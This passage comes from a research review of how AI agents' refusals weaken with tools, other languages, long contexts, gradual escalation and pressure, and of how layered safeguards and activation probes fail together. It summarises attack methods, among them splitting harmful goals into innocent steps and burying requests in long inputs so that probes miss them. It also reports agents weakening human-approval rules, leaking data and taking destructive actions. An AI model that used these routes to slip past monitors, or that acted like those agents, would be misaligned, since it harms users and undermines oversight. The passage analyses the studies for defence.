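The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a model does harm without calling a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. Mistral 7B chose to fetch the page for only 7.8% of the requests, which would make it look the safest of the seven. But it often answered harmfully from memory, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful in total. Across the seven models, about a third of the harmful calls came with a written refusal.

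The researchers also rewrote 147 of the requests to see what the decision depended on. Replacing the requested operation, such as explaining how to produce something, with a neutral one changed admission by 19 points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. Training models to refuse in plain text reduced harmful calls in the three cases where the model could still use tools normally, but did not eliminate them. Text refusal and tool refusal therefore seem to be related skills, but a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

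### Separating the tool from the instruction to use it

Giving a model a tool usually changes several things at once. The system prompt describes an agent, a description of the tool is added, and the model is expected to call the tool. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that Yu and colleagues had no condition in which the model could see the tool but had to answer in words.

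They added that condition using harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that supplies mock functions for carrying out each task. The table gives refusal rates for eight open models as the same requests moved step by step from chat to tool use.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tool visible, told to answer in words | Told to call the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
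| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

The agent prompt alone did little. Showing the models the tool lowered refusal in all eight, even when they were told to answer in words, and produced 23% to 62% of the total drop. Telling them to call the tool accounted for the rest. This supports Yu and colleagues' claim that the mere presence of a tool matters, though for most models it isn't the larger part of the effect.

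Refusal rates in chat also did little to predict refusal rates with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools one refused 9.6% of requests and the other 78.0%. Part of the gap between chat and tool use could come from differences in scoring, because a judging model assessed the chat answers while a program checked for calls to the harmful functions.

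Rodríguez and colleagues then looked at the models' activations. A harm direction calculated from chat prompts could still separate harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with a ROC-AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, but a request needed a higher harm score before the model refused it. In the research on languages, harmful requests had lower harm scores when translated into low-resource languages. Tools seem to raise the threshold for refusal instead. Both effects reduce the margin between a harmful request's score and that threshold, and they could combine.

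An attack gave more direct evidence that the margin is thinner with tools. It started with requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, and altered tokens step by step to make the refusal fail. Within 40 steps it broke 83% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with tools and none in chat. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 92% and 8%, and for the two Gemma models they were 20% to 25% and none. Ministral was weak in both settings, at 100% and 92%.

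With tools, the models were therefore much closer to failing on many requests that they refused in both settings. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the attack aimed for a tool call in one setting and a compliant answer in the other, which may not be equally hard to get. The samples also appear small, since most of the percentages are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests about a dozen requests per model.

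### Recent commercial models

The drop is smaller in the leading commercial models, at least when the tools are harmless. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that combined an image with text, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to pick pockets. In one condition the models answered directly, and in the other they could first use tools to zoom in on the image, label objects, read text in it or run code on it. The table shows the share of requests that each of a selection of the models failed to refuse, averaged over three benchmarks.

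| Model | Without tools | With tools | Increase (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 ± 0.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 ± 1.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 4.5 ± 0.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 ± 1.1 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | 10.4 ± 1.7 points |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | 12.6 ± 1.6 points |

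All 11 models failed more often with tools on all three benchmarks. None of these tools could carry out a request such as picking a pocket, so a new ability to do so can't explain the extra failures. These failures also depended little on what the tools returned. Models failed 34.2% of the time with a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture, compared with 34.0% with the real one.

A 2×2 test on the five commercial models also crossed tools with prompt style. Tools added 3.8 points to the failure rate with a minimal prompt and 4.2 with a structured one. The interaction was only 0.4 points, so prompt style explains almost none of the tools' effect.

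Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results bury the harmful request under other text. Failures rose with the number of tool calls, but each model determined how many calls it made, and a model that was going to refuse had no reason to zoom in on the image. The better evidence is that repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced failures in every model.

### Tools in another language

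If translation and tools both reduce the safety margin, an agent asked in an unfamiliar language should be especially likely to make a harmful call. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this on ten models, using the same 296 harmful behaviours in seven languages. Mean tool admission was 46.9% in English and 67.4% in the other six languages, and every model's average was higher in those languages than in English.

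Most of the rise came from the less-resourced languages. The rise was 9.0 points in Chinese and Hindi, but 26.2 points in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, fetched the page for 21.3% of harmful requests in English, 23.6% in Chinese and 77.4% in Igbo.

Harmless requests to summarise the same pages were used to test whether models simply call more tools when they are unsure what someone wants. The four commercial models admitted about 95% of these requests in both English and Igbo, but they admitted 73.3% of the harmful ones in Igbo, compared with 39.1% in English, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

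Fetching a page is not harmful by itself, so the answer matters too. In the four commercial models, the share of requests that led to both a fetch and a harmful answer rose from 17.7% in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages. The smallest models gave fewer harmful answers after a fetch, but often because they misunderstood the request.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion using STING, an automated attack on agents. One model divides a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent, and another asks the agent to carry them out one at a time, adapting when the agent refuses. The researchers used 176 prompts from AgentHarm and scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed. For the three models tested in seven languages, the scores barely depended on language. GPT-5.1 scored 32% to 41%, Gemini 3 Flash 51% to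 53%, and Qwen3-Next 72% to 78%.

Several differences between the two studies could explain their differing results. Chinese and Hindi are the only non-English languages in both, and Nawal and colleagues also found a modest rise in those. STING's least-resourced languages, Urdu and Telugu, have tens of millions of speakers each and far more text online than Igbo or Lao. One study also measured whether a model fetches a page, and the other whether it completes a whole harmful task. A model may readily do the first without doing the second.

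A persistent attacker may also erode so much of the safety margin that changing the language makes little further difference. That could explain the result for Qwen3-Next, against which 85% of STING's attacks succeeded in English, but it is a weaker explanation for GPT-5.1, against which 44% did. Poor tool use in some languages doesn't seem to explain the results, because all three models did harmless tasks about equally well in all seven languages. The most likely explanation is the choice of languages, which could be tested by running STING in Igbo and Lao.

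Petersen also writes that attacks became dramatically more successful when the attacker switched languages between stages. In the paper's figures for language switching, an attack instead counts as successful if it worked in any of the seven languages, which raises GPT-5.1's rate from 44% in English to 77%. But an attacker who tries seven languages gets seven sets of attempts. If those sets were independent, about 99% of the attacks would have succeeded at least once, so the rise to 77% is no evidence that mixing languages has a special effect.

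The benefit of asking gradually needs a similar correction. These are the harmful-task scores in English:

| Model | Single prompt | STING |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models. However, STING could try up to ten strategies per task, with up to ten messages in each, and the researchers kept the best score. The single prompt had only one try, so some of the doubling must come from the extra attempts. A fairer comparison would give the attacker ten differently worded single prompts.

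### Following local rules and resisting jailbreaks

Many of the rules an agent has to follow are specific to its deployment, such as not emailing anyone outside the company or not extending a robot arm beyond two metres. No general safety training covers rules like these. ASTRA tests whether models keep them. Hazan and colleagues simulated ten agents, including a coding assistant and a delivery drone, with 37 tools between them. They made 140 attempts to get the agents to break their instructions, using methods such as false claims of authority or urgency and text planted in a tool's results.

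Across 13 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between these scores and resistance to ordinary jailbreaks was −0.38, so models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to be slightly worse at keeping their rules. Llama 3.1 8B blocked 95% of the jailbreaks but only 54% of the attacks on its rules. Granite 3.3 2B blocked 29% of the jailbreaks and 88% of the attacks on its rules.

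There is only thin evidence for the paper's suggestion that resisting jailbreaks and keeping local rules might be at odds. If the two abilities were unrelated, 13 pairs of scores would still show a correlation at least this strong about one time in five. The negative sign also depends on the three Llama models, which all resisted jailbreaks very well but kept their rules poorly. Without them, the correlation is about +0.65. The safer reading is that a jailbreak score is little help in predicting whether a small model will keep local rules, and that the difference between model families matters more than any general trade-off.

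### Harmless calls in a harmful sequence

Most safeguards on tools check one call at a time, so they can miss a harmful task made up of calls that each pass. In the simulated bank, two transfers of $1,000 are each within the limit, but together they break the rule against splitting transfers. Looking up an address, reading a calendar and sending a message are each ordinary, but they can be combined to stalk someone. Cartagena and Teixeira, whose own software judged each call separately, cite work in which individually harmless calls were combined into harmful sequences with a success rate above 90%.

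A safeguard can catch the bank example by keeping a running total for each recipient, because someone has specified in advance the combined result that the calls must not produce. To catch stalking, it would have to infer a purpose from the sequence of calls, which requires the kind of judgement the rules were supposed to replace.

Dividing the work between agents can further hide its purpose, since each agent may see only a fragment. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* split harmful requests across several files and, in some conditions, had sub-agents read them for the main agent. The effect depended on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 was vulnerable to one version of the split with sub-agents, while Qwen3.6-Plus remained safe in all 11 conditions. Gemma 4 31B became less safe when a single agent read all the files, but almost never failed when sub-agents read them.

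## Long tasks, gradual escalation and pressure

An agent that has spent an afternoon on a company's accounts may have hundreds of pages in its context, the text a model reads before each step. It has also carried out a long series of ordinary requests, and someone may be waiting for the result. If it then approves a payment it should have stopped, the cause could be the amount of text, the series of requests that led up to the payment, or the pressure to finish. Long tasks usually involve all three, so comparing them with short tasks can't show which was responsible. That takes an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the others fixed, which few studies manage completely.

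### The amount of text

The simplest way to test the effect of length is to add text unrelated to the task. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this with tasks from AgentHarm in *When Refusals Fail*. In their main test, they inserted up to 200,000 random tokens after each task description. They kept the request and the tools the same and added no time pressure. Every task came with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so the agent had little planning to do.

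The four models responded differently. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5's was very high and stayed high up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in the test. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then more often as the text approached its maximum input length.

Grok 4 Fast initially refused about 80% of harmful tasks. According to the paper's abstract, that rate fell to about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but according to the results section it fell by half, which would be about 40%. No table of values resolves the discrepancy, so the safest conclusion is that the rate fell by at least half.

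The padding's content and position mattered as well as its length. At the same length, GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction than when it was random tokens, and fewest when it was a list of other tasks to ignore. Both models tested for position lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task.

Padding before the task is closer to an ordinary long job, where old work fills the context and the newest request comes last. The main results come from tests with the padding after the task, so they may overstate the effect of length on new requests. A rule given at the start of the job is in a worse position than a new request, because all the later work separates it from the agent's next action.

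### When lost ability looks like safety

With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's score for completing harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. Its score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%, so the drop on harmful tasks isn't clear evidence of improved safety.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If the model's ability halved, and the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, its harmful score should be

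0.5 × 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.32

of what it was, which matches the observed fall. Lost ability accounts for the larger part of it. The split is approximate, because some of the lost score on harmless tasks may also have come from refusals.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. For example, a model that has lost track of its task might reply that it can't help, and a judge could count this as a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability continued to decline.

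By contrast, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell, which would normally suggest a thinner safety margin. But it scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so it could hardly have done much harm at that length. A model whose refusals fell as quickly but which kept its ability would be much more dangerous, so this result could become more worrying as models get better at handling long contexts.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 showed something like a simple loss of safety. Up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and completed slightly more of the harmful tasks.

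A few refusals came only after the agent had begun calling tools. In Grok 4 Fast, these late refusals made up a larger share of all refusals when the context was long. Such runs count as safe in the refusal rate, although the agent may already have gathered the information needed for a harmful task.

Models can also lose ability for reasons unrelated to length. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office tasks in which a user eventually asks for an unsafe change to a file. They ran some models in more than one harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 23.1% of cases in the benchmark's own harness and 3.8% in another. But the second harness had mostly stopped the model from working. The share of harmless requests on which it changed a file also fell, from 91.9% to 6.4%.

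The unsafe rate was about a quarter of the harmless rate in the first harness and about 60% of it in the second. If anything, the agent had become less selective, though the second figure is based on only six unsafe changes.

To detect such cases, the researchers calculate a Safe Agency Score:

score = share of harmless tasks done correctly × (harmless change rate − unsafe change rate)

A negative difference counts as zero. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and so does one that makes unsafe changes as readily as harmless ones. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 68.5% in the first harness and 0.6% in the second.

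However, the score combines safety with usefulness. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the fewest unsafe changes of the nine models, at 20.5%, but scored only 45.2% because it also made fewer harmless changes. Someone choosing an agent for a dangerous job might reasonably prefer it to GPT-5.3 Codex. Reporting the harmless and unsafe rates side by side avoids having to weigh usefulness against safety in a single score.

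### One message or several

A harmful goal can reach an agent in a single message or over several. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 harmful tasks for agents with tools such as a browser, a terminal and a database. A language model rewrote each task as a sequence of two to seven messages with the same goal. Spreading the tasks over several messages raised the share that the agent completed for all six models tested, by an average of 16 percentage points.

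The rise was largest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at 27.1 points, and smallest for DeepSeek-v3.2, at 8.8. But DeepSeek already completed about 80% of the tasks from a single message, which left little room for a rise. Its odds of success roughly doubled, as did those of GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose by 14.2 points to about 51%.

This design keeps the goal and the tools fixed while changing the number of messages, but in about 70% of the tasks the rewriting also hid the harmful part behind an extra layer, such as a harmless-looking name. An agent may have failed because the request was disguised, and might have failed in the same way if the disguised version had arrived all at once. Putting the rewritten steps into a single message would test this.

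A smaller experiment came closer to isolating the effect of extra turns. On 70 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the researchers inserted simple, unrelated tasks between the original messages. Attacks succeeded more often as they added more of these tasks, although the harmful steps stayed the same. The success rate rose further when they spread the harmful task itself over more messages.

The unrelated tasks both added text and gave the agent a record of having cooperated, so this experiment still doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the earlier steps. Its result differs from the padding study, where added text mostly made agents worse at completing harmful tasks. A few simple tasks probably add too little text to have that effect, so any loss of caution would show up as a completed attack.

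Li and colleagues recovered some of the lost safety margin by having each agent try new tools in a sandbox beforehand and write notes on the harm the tools could do. With those notes in the agent's context, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell by an average of 30 percentage points.

### Changing the history behind a question

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how earlier turns affect role-play attacks on chat models. They kept the final question fixed but shuffled the earlier scenes, removed some of them or inserted a refusal. Each change made the model less likely to comply, and a refusal had more effect when it came late in the conversation.

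This is good evidence that a model's answer depends on the earlier conversation as well as on the final question. It also suggests that an earlier refusal helps protect later answers. But the attack had adjusted each conversation step by step to get a harmful answer, so almost any change to the conversation would probably have made the attack less effective. The test is weaker evidence about conversations that nobody has steered.

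The full attack succeeded on 94% of requests to Llama-3-8B, and removing the conversation history reduced this by 25.5%. About 70% of requests therefore still succeeded when each message arrived without the earlier ones, whether the reduction is in percentage points or proportional. The paper's conclusion that the failures fundamentally rely on accumulated history seems too strong.

Preventing the attack from retrying a step that had gone badly made it 19.7% less effective, almost as large a drop as removing the history caused. Some of the apparent danger of long conversations may come from the number of attempts they allow.

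The model's activations also changed suddenly rather than gradually. Their score along the refusal direction, where higher scores are associated with refusal, was 2.35 for the original harmful request. It was 0.13 after the first message of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third.

About 94% of the fall in the score had happened by the end of the first message. This may be partly because the message put the request more mildly and gave the model a role to play, so a low score could have been a reasonable response. Either way, the model's activations moved in a single step from the region associated with refusal to the one associated with compliance, and later messages in the attack moved them only slightly within that region. A monitor that looks for a slow decline could miss this sudden shift.

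### Gradual requests at work

*Boiling the Frog* tests gradual escalation in a more ordinary setting. Of its 157 chains of messages, 22 contain only harmless requests. In one of the others, the agent explains a company's rules for releasing software, then makes a legitimate correction to them. The user then mentions that a release is late, and finally asks the agent to weaken the requirement for human approval. The benchmark counts a failure only if a file ends up in an unsafe state, whatever the agent writes in its reply.

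Across nine models, agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. These figures show that many agents fail in such chains, but not that they fail because the chains are gradual.

Some evidence suggests that gradual escalation contributes to failures. Agents failed less often when the unsafe request came in the first message than when it came in messages 3 to 10. GPT-5.3 Codex failed on 72% of the chains that researchers classed as "slow-boil", compared with 23.1% of all cases.

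However, the early and late requests came from different chains, so some of the difference could come from what the user asked for. The middle messages also often added a deadline or an appeal to authority, which makes it hard to separate the effect of gradual escalation from the effect of pressure. A cleaner test would make the same request in two separate runs, once in the first message and once after a series of harmless edits.

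That comparison matters most for the worst results. In chains where the user asked for a change that weakened human control of an AI system, the average failure rate was 93.3%, and every model failed at least 70% of the time. Bisconti and colleagues point out that these changes resemble routine administration, so agents may not recognise them as unsafe. If an agent would make the same edit when asked in the first message, it had no safety margin for the earlier messages to erode.

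### Pressure from a supervisor

*Workerville*, the study in which agents behaved more safely under three bad influences than under two, is better designed to test one influence at a time. Luo and colleagues kept each of 210 tasks fixed while varying the supervisor, the fellow agents and the agent's memory, each of which could be good, neutral or bad. The table gives the share of runs, averaged over six models, in which agents disclosed information without authorisation when only one influence differed from neutral.

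| Influence changed | Good | Neutral | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | 5.3% | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Fellow agents | 2.4% | 16.5% | 23.4% |
| Memory | 3.7% | 16.5% | 40.9% |

In the paper's most striking comparison, disclosure rose from 4.3% with a supportive supervisor to 51.1% with an adverse one. This comparison uses only runs that could be matched by model and task. The adverse supervisor raised disclosure by about 35 points compared with a neutral one. The rest of the difference arises because agents disclosed less with a supportive supervisor than with a neutral one.

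The most harmful influence depended on the kind of failure. Fellow agents had the smallest effect on disclosure but the largest on destructive actions, which rose from 4.5% of runs when the other agents urged caution to 52.0% when they encouraged shortcuts. The adverse supervisor's effect also varied by model, raising disclosure by 54.9 points in GPT-5.2 but by only 8.8 in Tencent's HY-3.

These comparisons isolate the effect of the supervisor but not of pressure. The adverse supervisor demanded immediate progress and also asked the agent to skip approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations, while the supportive one told it to follow procedure. An agent that leaked information may have done so because it was told to, and might not have leaked it under a deadline alone.

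*PropensityBench* (2025) puts agents under operational pressure, such as scarce resources, time limits and urgent missions, and records which tools they call. Its premise is that models with extensive safety training rarely take a harmful option in a neutral setting, so a test without pressure may reveal little about their safety margin. An automated check confirms that each scenario has a solution. To measure the effect of pressure alone, a tester would run the same scenario with and without the deadline, changing nothing else.

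Such a test might not find that urgency reduces safety, since Llama broke the simulated bank's transfer limit less often in emergencies.

### Bad influences together

*Workerville* also tested every pair of bad influences. Adding their separate effects on disclosure gives predicted rates of 58.6% for the supervisor and fellow agents, 76.1% for the supervisor and memory, and 47.8% for fellow agents and memory, with an average of 60.8%. The observed rates were 58.9%, 60.2% and 63.6%, with an average of 60.9%.

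On average, two bad influences together did almost exactly as much harm as the sum of their separate effects, but the individual pairs did not match that sum. All three observed rates were close to 60%, so fellow agents and memory must have done at least 11 points more harm together than predicted, and the supervisor and memory at least 12 points less. Each rate comes from around 1,000 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

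With all three influences, the predicted disclosure rate is 83.0%, but agents disclosed information in only 52.3% of runs, with each model weighted equally. The similar rates may arise because some tasks lead to disclosure under almost any bad influence and others hardly ever do, which leaves few tasks for a second influence to affect. That would explain a plateau, but not the fall that came with the third influence.

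Good influences didn't reliably offset bad ones either. Under an adverse supervisor, fellow agents who urged caution reduced disclosure by only 6.3 points. When the agent had a bad memory, adding both a supportive supervisor and cautious fellow agents raised disclosure from 42.4% to 52.0%.

Luo and colleagues have not established what caused that rise. It may be partly an artefact, because the comparison covers only 768 of the 1,092 possible pairs of runs. If agents that behaved safely were less likely to finish under the more crowded conditions, the remaining runs would look less safe. Each model also attempted each task only once under each condition, and all but one model ran with reasoning mode off.

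### Complexity and concealment

Long tasks are often complicated, which can make a harmful purpose harder to notice among the many steps but also make the task harder to complete. Someone who counts only completed harmful tasks might therefore see no change, even if the agent had become much less likely to refuse.

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) introduces OASIS, a benchmark that independently varies how complex a task is and how well the request conceals its purpose. A tester can therefore compare an openly harmful request with a disguised one at the same level of complexity. The benchmark also labels the harm at each step, which can help distinguish an agent that refused at the start from one that began the harmful work and got stuck.

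MT-AgentRisk and *Boiling the Frog* can't make that comparison, because disguise, extra steps and a longer history occur together in most of their tasks. They still help measure how an agent copes with the whole combination, but are less useful for deciding whether to shorten the context, check requests for hidden purposes or remove the deadline.

### Long conversations in use

Evidence from real use doesn't separate the effects of these stresses either. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, but those conversations could also involve a gradual change of subject and a user's growing distress.

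OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test the company later built from such cases. It uses long conversations, based on real situations, that the company selected because models were likely to fail in them. The company's estimate of over 95% reliability comes from this test. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated evaluation rated 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where such conversations are rare and usually less difficult.

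In May 2026 OpenAI reported that further updates had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not give the starting rates. A model already 95% reliable could not improve by 50%, so the newer test must be harder than the earlier one, and the two results don't form a trend.

In those updates, the company also trained its models to connect a request with earlier warning signs, and added short safety summaries that carry such signs from one conversation to the next. An ordinary question about medicine doses, for example, can mean something different after a user has mentioned wanting to die. In tests spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Clearing the history would reduce the stress that a long conversation puts on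 a model, but it would also remove the information the model needs to recognise the danger.

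## When several safeguards fail for the same reason

A harmful request to an AI product usually has to get past several safeguards. Training makes the model likely to refuse it. An input filter can reject the request before the model answers, and an output filter can block the answer. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, can flag harmful use. If the model calls a tool anyway, permissions limit what the tool can do. Each safeguard misses some requests, and developers count on another to catch them. This backup works much less well when one condition, such as an unfamiliar language, weakens several safeguards at once.

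### How a shared weakness adds up

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful inputs and fail independently, 0.1% of harmful inputs (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful inputs are of an unfamiliar kind, and that each layer misses 60% of those. Within each kind of input, the layers still fail independently. The share that gets past all three is

0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.6³ = 0.00095 + 0.0108, or about 1.2%

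Someone who tested each layer on the whole mixture would measure a miss rate of 12.5% and expect 0.125³, or about 0.2%, to get through. The true figure is six times as high, and the unfamiliar inputs account for 92% of it.

A harmful input that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the next, because the first miss is evidence that the input is unfamiliar. The first layer misses 12.5% of harmful inputs, the second misses 22% of those the first let through, and the third misses 43% of those that got past both. An attacker who sent only unfamiliar inputs would get 21.6% of them past all three layers.

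This is a common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) add that the cause needs a coupling mechanism, which lets it affect several components together. In the example, the cause is the unfamiliar kind of input, and the coupling mechanism might be that all three layers learned from similar data. In the experience of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, an increased potential for such failures often contributes substantially to the risk from a fault.

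Of three possible improvements, replacing one of the original layers with one that misses 10% of both kinds of input would lower the combined miss rate the most, from 1.2% to 0.28%. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness as the original three would lower it to 0.66%, although multiplying the average miss rates predicts 0.02%. Halving every layer's miss rate on familiar inputs would lower it only to 1.1%.

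A weak correlation between layers can hide all this. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that examine the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the example, ρ is only 0.11 for any two layers, yet the prediction for three layers is wrong by a factor of six. Their own tests of jailbreak defences found that much of the shared failure came from some requests being harder to defend against than others, which is the same effect.

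Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in one in ten if their failures coincide perfectly.

Software engineers learned decades ago that programs developed separately can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts. The paper also cites a newer test with programs written by AI models, where a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

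### Probes on long inputs

Long inputs and unfamiliar languages can make a model less likely to refuse. If they also weaken a monitor, it offers little protection in those cases.

Google DeepMind found such a weakness while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on long ones, in which a harmful request came with up to a million tokens of code. They compared the probes with language models prompted to do the same job.

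| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

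The linear probe scores every token and takes the average. If the 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, but the other tokens can still outweigh them because there are so many.

The rolling-window probe instead takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the amount of surrounding text matters much less. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a long input has more chances to score high by accident. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

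Flash-Lite and the older probes both missed far more attacks when the inputs were long, even though Flash-Lite reads text and the probes read activations, which might be expected to give them different weaknesses. A system that layered the two would have looked strong in a test on short prompts. The larger Flash model held up well, so this weakness isn't common to all language-model monitors. Long inputs can also affect refusal, but the study didn't measure whether Gemini itself refused less often on the same inputs, so it doesn't show that monitoring and refusal failed together.

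The new design fixed only the length problem. The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages, while Flash missed 14%. On a set of automatically generated adaptive attacks, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

They also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe decides the clear cases and passes only prompts with intermediate scores to the language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, on a measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. They report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

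In a cascade, the language model doesn't check every input. If the probe gives an attack a confidently low score, the language model never sees it. Under a distribution shift, the cascade therefore works only if the probe becomes unsure. The linear probe's near-total failure on long inputs shows that a probe can instead be wrong about nearly every attack.

### Classifiers on unseen datasets

Ordinary tests can miss such weaknesses because the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much difference this makes for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin compared the usual method, training on part of every dataset and testing on the rest, with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out.

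For a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the ROC-AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The chance of scoring a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. The ROC-AUC fell by a similar amount for Gemma-3-27B, 8.0 points, and by about twice as much for two small Qwen models.

Fomin investigated whether shortcuts were the explanation. Some of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, if all the emails in training are harmless, anything formatted like an email looks safe. A second classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Of the 50 most influential features in a related classifier, 14 lost at least half of their weight when one particular dataset was left out of training.

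However, removing those 14 features changed the ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The model's signals for a prompt's source and for its harmfulness partly overlap, which may be why seven standard repairs also failed to close the gap.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried a simpler change. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and read the activations there. This raised the ROC-AUC on unseen datasets slightly, by up to about 4 points depending on the model. For two of the three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the benefit seems to come mostly from asking for a classification.

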